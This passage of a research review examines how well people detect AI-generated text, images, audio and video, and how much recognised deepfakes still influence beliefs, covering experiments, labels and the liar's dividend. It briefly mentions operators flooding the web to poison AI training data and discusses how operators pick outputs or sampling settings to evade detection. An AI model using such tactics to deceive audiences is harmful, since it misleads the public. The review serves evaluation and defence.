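Schroeder and colleagues describe two further harms. Thousands of AI personas could harass a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life, and the abuse may be unbearable even if the target knows it is automated. Operators can also fill the web with text for AI companies to collect as training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit, seems to have this purpose. No human needs to read such text, so p doesn't apply. Most of Schroeder and colleagues' wider predictions about coordinated AI agents are conditional, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still describes the full capabilities of such "swarms" as emerging.

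A different kind of harm occurs when the public disbelieves something true. Researchers call the benefit to a guilty person the "liar's dividend". In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno report five experiments with over 15,000 Americans, in which politicians gained support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. This worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media. The finding on video may not last, since the experiments predate today's video generators. A denial can also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a commander on trial who calls a genuine recording fake may still delay the case and force an expensive dispute between experts.

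This last harm, the liar's dividend, should shrink if people can tell fakes from genuine recordings. But viewers who call everything fake also have a p of 1, because they recognise every fake. If a test counted only the fakes people caught, these viewers would make a model look harmless, even though they would also dismiss genuine recordings, which is exactly the response the commander wants.

### What the model leaves open

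The formula's inputs must be estimated separately, and several are uncertain. We need to know how often people notice AI content when nobody has told them to look for it, and whether they do so by telling it apart from genuine content or by suspecting everything. We also need to know how far unrecognised content shifts opinions, and whether the effect grows when people see the same claim repeatedly, which the formula ignores. Reach is uncertain too. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. In deciding whether detectability is reassuring, the most important unknown is probably how much of the effect remains after a viewer recognises the content. If most of it remains, even a model whose output everybody can spot would be nearly as useful to an operator as an undetectable one.

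## Experiments on how well people spot AI content

Dozens of experiments bear on p, the chance that a viewer recognises content as AI-made. In *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues combined results from 56 papers covering 86,155 participants, which they found through searches in June and October 2024. They included only tests of high-quality deepfakes, a term they applied to AI-made text as well as audio, images and video. On average, people classified 55.5% of items correctly, while guessing would give 50%.

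| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Each interval is the range in which the true average plausibly lies. All five intervals include 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance level in every medium. That conclusion is too strong for audio, where the interval is so wide that people could on average be fairly good at detection or worse than guessing.

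An average may also be the wrong measure. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from before the end of 2023 and summarised them in words instead of pooling their results. The studies measured performance in different ways, and accuracy varied widely with factors such as the quality of the fake and how familiar viewers were with its subject.

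In *As Good As A Coin Toss* (2024), Cooke and colleagues tried to make their test more like a social media feed. Earlier experimenters had often told participants what share of the items was fake or corrected each answer immediately, which feeds don't do. The 1,276 participants classified 51.2% of items correctly, with accuracy ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for videos with sound. An earlier survey of more than 3,000 people, *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), had similar results, with accuracy below 50% for images and never above 60% for other media.

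All of these figures are out of date, because the fakes came from generators available in 2024 or earlier. Cooke and colleagues warned that people might already be worse at spotting fakes than their results suggested.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* recognised 64.6% of the genuine items but only 38.8% of the items that contained AI content. They tended to answer "real" whatever they saw, which can't be seen from a single accuracy figure. Diel and colleagues probably found the same tendency, since they separately calculated that the chance of detecting a deepfake was only 39%.

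Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two things that affect such scores. Sensitivity is the ability to tell fake from real, and response bias is a general tendency to give one of the answers. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H (the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of genuine items that the viewer calls fake):

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

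response bias: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.7) is 0.524 and Z(0.3) is −0.524. If d′ is zero, the viewer labels genuine items "fake" as often as fake ones, so the answers don't show which items are fake. A positive c means the viewer tends to answer "real", and a negative c means they tend to answer "fake".

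A viewer with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05, and a c of zero. The average rates in the coin-toss experiment give a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.33, so the participants could barely tell the difference and leaned clearly towards "real".

### What happens when fakes are rare

About half the items in a typical detection test are fake. If exactly half are fake, and a viewer flags 70% of the fakes and 30% of the genuine items, 70% of their flags are right. If the same viewer scrolls through 10,000 items in a feed where 1% are fake, they flag 70 of the 100 fakes and 2,970 of the 9,900 genuine items, so only 70 of their 3,040 flags, or about 2.3%, are right.

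Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the general formula. If π is the chance that an item is fake before anyone looks at it, then:

share of flagged items that are fake = Hπ ÷ [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

When fakes are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. In the example, where 1% of items are fake, raising the hit rate from 70% to 100% would increase that share only from 2.3% to 3.3%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 3% would increase it to 19%. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and the real share of fakes surely differs between platforms and topics.

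A viewer whose suspicions are nearly always wrong has good reason to become less suspicious. Suppose this viewer tolerates false alarms on only 1% of genuine items. With d′ still at 1.05, they would catch about 10% of fakes. An evaluator who measured p as 0.7 in the laboratory would therefore overestimate the same person's detection rate at home by a factor of seven, even though that person's eyesight and knowledge hadn't changed.

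### Results for newer generators

In the most recent experiments on video, people did a little better than chance. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, recruited 973 Americans in November 2025 and showed each of them nine genuine videos of everyday scenes and nine from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, all without sound. Participants classified 62.5% of the videos correctly. Their average d′ of 0.66 indicates some ability to tell the two kinds apart, and their average c, which was close to zero, indicates little bias toward either answer.

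Participants also predicted their own scores realistically, at 62% on average, but overrated themselves compared with other people. Those who were overconfident in individual answers said they were more willing to share the videos. This is only a correlation between self-reports, but if it holds in real feeds, confident misjudgements may help fakes spread further.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people watch 36 clips. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it varied widely between techniques. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. The study used only six clips per technique, and different programs made them, so the technique itself may not explain the gap.

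Viewers in the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues judged 36% of the genuine clips and about 57% of the AI clips to be AI-made. Exactly half the clips were AI-made, and viewers gave that answer slightly under half the time. This suggests they had no overall bias towards assuming clips were synthetic, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that they did. Genuine nature footage was an exception, because viewers took just over half of it for AI.

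The strongest evidence that people can spot AI-generated images comes from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. They tested 1,664 adults on real photographs mixed with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and participants averaged 85.2% accuracy. People on phones did worse than those on computers. A follow-up by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reports that accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. Participants' hits and false alarms show almost no bias toward calling portraits AI-generated or real, so general suspicion doesn't explain the high scores.

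Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that their task was unusually narrow and clean, with participants seeing one portrait at a time from a curated set. Participants also had four practice trials with feedback. Another possibility is that people are learning what AI portraits look like, though the researchers couldn't test this.

Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* reports on a much larger study, in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. They did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes. Cooke and colleagues had found the reverse, with 46.6% accuracy on images of faces and 54.7% on landscapes.

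Experiments can disagree even about which company's image generator is harder to spot. People in the survey by Livernoche and colleagues spotted OpenAI's images more often than those from Imagen 3, whereas Kim and Kim's participants found the Imagen 3 portraits easier to spot than OpenAI's. The two experiments used different subjects and different ways of prompting the generators, which may explain the disagreement.

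How well people judge cloned voices depends on what they are asked to recognise. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (2026), a test with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 public figures. In 41% of responses, listeners judged a clone and a genuine recording of the same person to be two different people.

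An operator who fakes a call from a politician needs listeners to believe the politician is speaking, so their judgements about identity are more relevant to the harm than their judgements about whether the voice is AI-generated. The survey nevertheless includes the explicit reassurance that a voice has much less potential to deceive or cause harm if listeners can reliably distinguish it.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested listeners on the opening lines of scam calls, some read by people and some by AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. Listeners got only 37.5% right, and Bhatti and colleagues report a d′ near zero. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 37.5% accuracy would give a d′ of about −0.6 if listeners had no bias toward answering "human" or "AI". A d′ of −0.6 would mean that listeners heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion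 from it. With 22 participants and 16 clips, neither figure is precise.

Ordinary readers still find AI content hardest to spot in text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news fragments on two scales: whether a human or a machine wrote them, and whether the news was legitimate or fake. This avoids confusing AI authorship with falsehood. Average authorship ratings were almost the same for human and machine text, and none of the six models stood out.

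However, this evidence is limited, despite the 1,054 participants. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves few human ones for comparison, and the models were old (GPT-4o was the newest). The paper also reports 2,318 judgements in total but says that every participant made at least five, which would require at least 5,270.

Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists small studies in which running coaches, surgeons and psychologists struggled to tell AI text from text by their peers. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

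Accuracy was 50.7% for silent clips in the coin-toss experiment and 62.5% in Xue and colleagues' more recent one, but the clips, viewers and procedures all differed, so the increase does not show that people have become better at spotting AI video. Comparisons within a single experiment are fairer, and they tend to show that newer generators fool people more often, as in the survey by Livernoche and colleagues. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that Högemann and colleagues also found that people spotted far fewer images from more advanced models.

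### Looking for fakes and ordinary viewing

In nearly all these experiments, participants knew they were supposed to spot AI content. Lewis and colleagues tested whether people notice a deepfake when they aren't looking for one. They split 1,093 people in Britain into three groups, and each group watched five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips. The second saw four genuine clips and a deepfake by a visual effects artist, without any warning. Both groups then said whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary.

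Of the viewers who saw the deepfake, 32.9% reported something odd, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips. Given the margin of error, the deepfake could have prompted up to about five extra reports per 100 viewers. Viewers who already knew about deepfakes reported oddities more often, but they did so about as much when every clip was genuine, so they seem to have been more suspicious rather than better at spotting deepfakes.

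Lewis and colleagues told the third group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake and asked which. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else, while 45% picked more than one clip and so mistook at least one genuine video for a deepfake.

Among the warned viewers who picked exactly one clip, 39.3% still chose the right one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The scoring was also strict. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each video with 65% accuracy has only a 12% chance of getting five in a row right.

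A warning gave people a modest ability to find the fake, and without one the fake made no visible difference to what they reported. This is the best direct evidence that a laboratory estimate of p may not carry over to ordinary viewing. However, Lewis and colleagues used only one deepfake, which was very good and had harmless content. Even without a warning, people might notice a crude fake, or one in which a politician says something wildly out of character. They may also notice something odd without concluding that an AI system made it.

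Cooke and colleagues' experiment looked like a feed, but their participants still knew they were supposed to classify what they saw. They also couldn't read comments or check where a video came from, which people can do online. The missing comments would tend to make the laboratory harder than real life, while the instruction to look for fakes would make it easier. Nobody has measured which matters more across a whole feed. (Whether a warning also weakens a fake's influence on what people believe is a separate question.)

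### Training and practised readers

People can get better at spotting AI content with help. Diel and colleagues found that participants who had help averaged 65.1% accuracy (interval 55.2% to 74.5%). Some of that help came from software, so not all of the gain counts as human detectability. Somoray and colleagues found mixed results from attempts to improve detection.

Training can simply make people more suspicious. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, cite an experiment in which training improved people's detection of AI faces by nearly 20 percentage points but made them 5 points worse at recognising real ones. In a feed where fakes are rare, such training could lead people to mistakenly flag more content than before.

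Kamali and colleagues got a better result with 32 US government analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session on the typical flaws of AI images, and then judged 40 different images. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, to separate the effect of the training from any difference in difficulty between the sets.

Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, with an interval from 2.7 to 15.4 points. Most of the gain came from the analysts mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes. Their d′ rose by 0.36, and c showed no clear change. This is good evidence that a short course can improve sensitivity itself. But the analysts took the second test straight after the session, with unlimited time for each image, and the images came from older generators.

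Feedback alone can help too. In *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), participants who were told whether each answer was right classified 22.1 of 32 images correctly on average, compared with 18.0 for those without feedback. Adding lessons on editing techniques made no clear difference. The fakes were edited photographs rather than AI images, and Hoq and colleagues didn't test how long the improvement lasted.

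The most impressive human detectors had no formal training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were AI-written. Four who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guess, labelling 56.7% of AI articles and about 52% of human ones as AI-written. A fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience.

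These five identified 92.7% of the AI articles in the first round and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI. Their majority vote was wrong only once across 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to escape detection. The clues they looked for included formulaic structure and words that AI systems overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Simply knowing about AI content doesn't seem to make people as accurate. In the coin-toss experiment, people who called themselves highly familiar with AI media scored 51.9%, compared with 51.1% for those unfamiliar with it.

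Russell and colleagues' result is strong evidence that AI text in 2025 contained clues that people could learn to see. It is weaker evidence that any one practised reader is reliable. One of the five readers caught only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model that came out during the experiment, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound more human. The group's vote didn't reflect these misses because the other four readers did well. A typical social media post is also much shorter than the articles in the experiment, so it gives a reader fewer clues.

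How much such readers protect everyone else depends on what they do after spotting an AI article. If 5% of an audience can spot nearly all AI articles, p rises by only a few points. But their skill could reduce the content's reach if one of them exposed an article publicly or a newspaper hired them to check a story before running it. False alarms would matter in that role. With a 92.7% hit rate and a 4% false alarm rate, only about 19% of the articles a reader flagged would be AI-written if 1% of all articles were.

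Software can now identify AI content as well as the best people can. Kim, Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classified 92.8% of their portraits correctly, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the latest general-purpose models identify AI text as well as specialised detectors do. A reader with access to such a model can check an article without years of practice, though they first need a reason to check.

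### Operators choose what to publish

As with the GPT-2 news stories, an average detection rate can be misleading when an operator publishes only the most convincing outputs. Suppose viewers have a 75% chance of recognising an image as AI-made for nine in ten of a model's images, but only a 25% chance for the rest. The average detection rate is 70%. If an operator generates 100 images and posts the ten most convincing, the detection rate for those ten is 25%, and an evaluator who reported the average would have overstated p almost threefold.

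Even a poor generator can be useful if the operator selects its best images. If 5% of its images are good enough and attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one good image in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 92% for 50 attempts. A better generator would save the operator time, but it might not make the published image more convincing.

Some researchers already select in this way. The designers who made clips for Sarfraz and colleagues generated several candidates for each and kept the best. Xue and colleagues screened their videos for realism, then tested 58 on another group of people before choosing 42. Both studies therefore measured how well people spot content that is closer to what a careful operator might publish than to what the generators usually produce. Such selection makes sense for studying deception, but it makes the accuracy figures hard to compare with results from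 unselected outputs.

Operators can also change how a model writes. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 with different rules for choosing each next word. After practising on ten examples, students scored 77% on text produced under a loose rule, but only 64% when the model could choose only among its 40 likeliest words. A software detector, by contrast, scored 88% on the restricted text and 81% on the other, because the restricted model repeated common words unusually often. The model was the same in both cases, so its detectability depended partly on a setting the operator controls.

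Selecting convincing outputs takes effort and doesn't always work. Operators may be no better than anyone else at judging which outputs are convincing. They could test candidates on a few people first, but some of the images that fooled a small group would have done so by luck and would fool fewer people next time. An evaluator who wants to measure p for selected outputs faces the same problem, and should choose the best outputs with one group of viewers and measure detection with another. An operator who posts thousands of machine-written comments without reading them isn't selecting, so the average across all outputs is the right figure for that operation.

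## Experiments on content that people know or suspect is fake

An operator who selects a model's most convincing outputs assumes that content loses its effect on people who recognise it. Researchers can test this by telling people that content is AI-made or fake and measuring whether it still influences them. The results are evidence about E_r, the average effect on a viewer who recognises the content.

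A full test needs three groups: people who see the content and know it is AI-made or false, people who see it without knowing, and people who don't see it. Few experiments include all three. It also matters whether researchers tell participants that the content is AI-made or that it is false. These mean nearly the same thing only for supposed recordings, such as a fake confession.

### Fake confessions and accusations

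In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers disregard a confession on video, as they should, once they know that the video is a deepfake. They ran three experiments, published their hypotheses in advance, and made their own deepfakes so that nobody could have seen the videos before.

In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, the video seemed to show an invented local government official, John Carter, secretly filmed in a bar. He admits taking a bribe and says the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey, according to the script in Clark and Lewandowsky's supplement, *Seeing is Believing*. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". All participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from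 −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Zero meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

In the first experiment, people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning gave an average rating of 0.87. A control group, who watched a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, averaged −0.40. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

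Disbelief in the warning doesn't seem to explain these ratings. Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 said that the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. When Clark and Lewandowsky asked for reasons, 28 of those 52 said Carter was guilty and pointed to what he said in the video.

The second experiment added viewers who got no warning and viewers who got only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It also added a genuine video, in which an actor performed the same script and nobody altered the footage. The control group, who again couldn't hear the confession, averaged −0.29. The other groups gave these average guilt ratings:

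| Warning | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed more than half of the deepfake's effect, but viewers still leaned towards "guilty". The 47 people who received either warning and said that the deepfake was fake also leaned towards "guilty", with an average of 0.43.

In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess to eating a burger. Viewers who saw the deepfake after the specific warning averaged 1.04, and the 30 of them who accepted that it was fake averaged 0.67. People who saw the genuine version without a warning averaged 2.00. The result is harder to interpret because there was no control group this time, and people who had seen no video might also have leaned towards "yes".

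Psychologists call this pattern the continued influence effect. Information keeps some of its effect on people's judgement after they learn it is false. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes one explanation, which is that people build a mental model of what happened and a correction leaves a gap in it. If they have no other account, they fill the gap with the discredited one.

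Their own experiments fit that account. They gave 1,250 people in Britain a briefing about an invented hit-and-run by an unknown driver. Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness told a podcast that the driver was a local politician. Some first read a warning both that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers were still more convinced of it than people who had read only the briefing.

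A second experiment, with another 1,250 people, also varied the witness's credibility. A voiceover introduced the witness to some viewers as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions and to others as a respected doctor. Among viewers who received both the warning and the negative introduction, the deepfake's effect was still about half as large as among those who received the positive introduction and no warning. These samples are much larger than Clark and Lewandowsky's, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the remaining effect.

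A more serious objection is that all of these people are fictional. If you ask someone whether a character in a story took a bribe, they may answer from the story, and a confession is part of the story even if a caption calls it fake. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this confusion in participants' written explanations, but accept that they can't rule it out. Participants also knew nothing else about Carter. A voter judging a real mayor would have other information, so the effect of a known fake might well be smaller.

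### Damage to real politicians

In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues avoided the problem of fictional characters by using real politicians in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes the research in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. More than 3,000 adults took part in up to three surveys over a week in 2021. In each country, participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

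Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, probably because the statements were so out of character. They still thought less of both politicians afterwards. Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters, while people who already disliked the politicians had little room to lower their ratings.

Viewers' doubts were reported as averages, so some of the damage to the politicians' standing could have come from a minority who believed the video was real. If that were the main cause, a correction should have repaired much of it. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, which made them more doubtful that the footage was real but didn't undo the damage. General advice on spotting fabricated news, which other participants read beforehand, had almost no effect on any outcome.

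The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. The Pelosi video also made people think worse of her without making them more sympathetic to the riot. A recognised deepfake might therefore help an operator who wants to smear a candidate shortly before an election, but offer much less to one who wants to spread the views that the candidate appears to express.

Fact-checks worked better in another study. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), 2,085 people saw fabricated scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Perhaps the results differ because a fact-check can refute a factual allegation such as corruption, while watching Pelosi praise rioters may leave an unpleasant impression that doesn't depend on any particular fact.

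Both experiments show why evaluators shouldn't use credibility to measure effect. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), which reports a further experiment with 802 people, criticises research on visual disinformation for often doing this and so overlooking changes in attitude. The problem is probably common outside the laboratory too. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* describes an analysis of a database of political deepfakes, most of which were not intended to mislead. Some were satire, and many were meant to make a candidate look good. A detection test would count such a video as a failure if viewers recognised it as fake.

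### Telling readers that an AI wrote the text

Text usually persuades by giving reasons, and those reasons are equally good whoever wrote them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers treat them that way. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an argument about one of four policies on which few people have firm views, such as paying college athletes. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors.

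One group of participants was told that an expert AI model had written the policy argument they read, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author. Among participants who received a label, 92.0% believed it. Reading the argument moved participants' support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

The AI label made hardly any difference. Readers who saw it moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. This is the right comparison for evaluating a law that requires AI labels, but it is less useful for estimating E_r, because 31% of the people without a label had guessed that an AI wrote the text.

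A better comparison for that purpose is between the AI-label group and readers who thought the author was human. The AI-label group moved 1.04 points less than those readers, and 1.82 points less after Gallegos and colleagues excluded everyone who disbelieved their label. The margin of error for the second figure runs from 3.74 points less to 0.10 points more. So there may well be a penalty for AI authorship, but it is small compared with the effect of the argument. The penalty seemed larger among older people, at about 3 points.

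The label flatteringly described the model as an expert trained in US policy. A label such as "written by a chatbot" might have reduced persuasion more. The arguments also relied on evidence and logic, and Gallegos and colleagues, in the 2025 preprint, expect labels to reduce persuasion more when AI text imitates a personal, human voice. Influence operations often need such a voice. For example, a post from an invented fisherman about what the undersea cable will do to his catch persuades partly because readers think he exists.

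*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. In one, participants judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label named an AI rather than a human as the author. In another, participants rated an AI adviser as less competent than a human one but were just as willing to use or share its advice. These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, because people's ratings of an argument don't necessarily match how much it changes their views.

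### "AI-generated" labels and "false" labels

Wittenberg and colleagues compared the effects of different labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Most posts had a small banner underneath. Some banners said how the image was made ("generated using artificial intelligence"), while others warned of harm, for example by saying that the image could mislead people.

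In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers varied. A label saying that someone had manipulated or fabricated the image reduced it by 0.27, and a "false" label by 0.23. In the second, a label calling the content both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34. These effects are modest, but some participants said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, so people who take in the information may respond more strongly. Every participant saw a post, so the experiments couldn't measure how much of the images' effect the labels removed.

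In both experiments, telling people only that an image was AI-generated made no clear difference to whether they said they would share or like the post. The other three labels in the first experiment did make people less willing to share the post. If people behave as they say they will, recognising an image as AI-made might weaken its effect on the viewer while doing little to limit its reach.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, separated AI authorship from falsehood more completely. They showed participants 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written some versions and people had written the others, and some carried inaccurate labels. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headline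 was true or false, and even when a person had written it.

Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find out why. Readers assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When they were told that the AI had only polished the text or produced a first draft, the label no longer made them sceptical. So readers take AI authorship as a sign of unreliability, but a weak one that depends on what they imagine the AI did.

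The Debrief covered research in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. The other experiments here give no reason to expect this surprising result in general, but it would be unwise to assume that noticing AI authorship automatically protects people from false claims.

### Visible flaws, realism and general suspicion

A video's quality still affects how credible people find it. Wegmann and colleagues showed Americans different versions of an educational video about viruses. Some had ordinary defects, such as a ghostly double image, and others had a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Visual distortions and flaws in the deepfakes both made what the presenter said less credible, but viewers learned about as much with these flaws as without them. They apparently took in information from a presenter they found less convincing,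 just as viewers of the Pelosi deepfake took in an impression of her.

The videos were lessons with no false claims for the flaws to reveal, and the double image involved no AI. Poor quality seems to make people distrust a video whatever caused the flaws, so an operator with bad software loses some credibility even among viewers who never realize the video was made with AI.

For images, perceived realism is associated with belief. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI images and 20 true headlines with real photographs. On scales from 0 to 10, each extra point in a fake image's realism rating was associated with 0.36 points more belief in the false headline, and each extra point for how strongly the image seemed to prove the headline was associated with 0.29 points more.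 Some of this association could run the other way, since people who already find a story plausible may see its picture as more realistic.

After the participants learned which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the realism of the image no longer predicted belief. If the pattern holds more widely, a better image generator increases the effect on people who don't know that a claim is false but adds little for those who do. However, Guo and colleagues made the correction unusually easy to apply by telling people directly which headlines were false, asking them to use that information, and leaving the pictures out of the final ratings.

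Suspicion can reduce a fake's influence even when viewers don't firmly judge it to be fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning made viewers no more likely to identify the video as a deepfake, but it reduced the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. Viewers may have decided that the video was poor evidence without deciding whether it was a deepfake. A test that only asks people to classify videos would not detect this protective effect.

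Spearing and colleagues gave one version of their false witness an Indian accent, expecting British viewers to trust her less. Instead, viewers found her more convincing than the version with a British accent and thought she was less likely to be a deepfake. The researchers suggest that flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent. Among viewers who received no warning, those who suspected the British-accented video was fake also tended to be less sure of the politician's guilt, but the correlation was weak (−0.24).

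General suspicion also affects genuine material. The same general warning lowered the guilt rating for the genuine video of Carter from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings for this reason.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit people's suspicion of fakes by calling it a deepfake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Lewis and colleagues distinguish this from a broader loss of trust in all online video, which occurs because people know that convincing deepfakes exist. Both create uncertainty, which makes it easier for people to believe whatever suits them.

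Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments show that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can reduce its influence on viewers. Viewers who were warned that the genuine video of Carter was a deepfake gave an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. The difference was smaller for the genuine video of the influencer (1.56 with a warning and 2.00 without) and could be due to chance. The warnings seemed to come from a social media platform, which has no obvious motive to protect a corrupt official. A denial from the official himself might be less effective.

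In the experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, by contrast, politicians' denials mostly failed against video. The two results may be compatible. People may trust a platform's warning about a video more than the excuses of the person in it, and an invented official has no reputation to weigh against the footage.

Doubt about genuine material may not change opinions much either. In an experiment by Marquart, of the University of Copenhagen, 788 people completed two surveys three days apart. Accusing a genuine video of misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and the effect lasted until the second survey. The accusations didn't change participants' preferences on the policy that the video discussed. Participants also found the accusation of disinformation less believable than the milder accusation of misinformation. Falsely calling a recording a deepfake probably does the most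 damage when the recording is needed as proof, as in a criminal case or a corruption scandal, and less when it is just one more argument about policy.

### How large is E_r?

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment has the three groups needed to estimate how much of an effect remains after people recognize content as fake. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's (2.14 + 0.29). With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points (0.62 + 0.29), or about 37% of the unwarned effect. Among people who accepted after either warning that the video was fake, about 30% of the effect remained.

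These are rough estimates from groups of 34 to 48 people. Based on the published test results, the 0.91 could plausibly be as low as about 0.2 or as high as 1.6, which would put the surviving share between roughly a tenth and two thirds. Some unwarned viewers also suspected the deepfake, so the effect on viewers who were completely fooled may have been larger, which would make the surviving share smaller.

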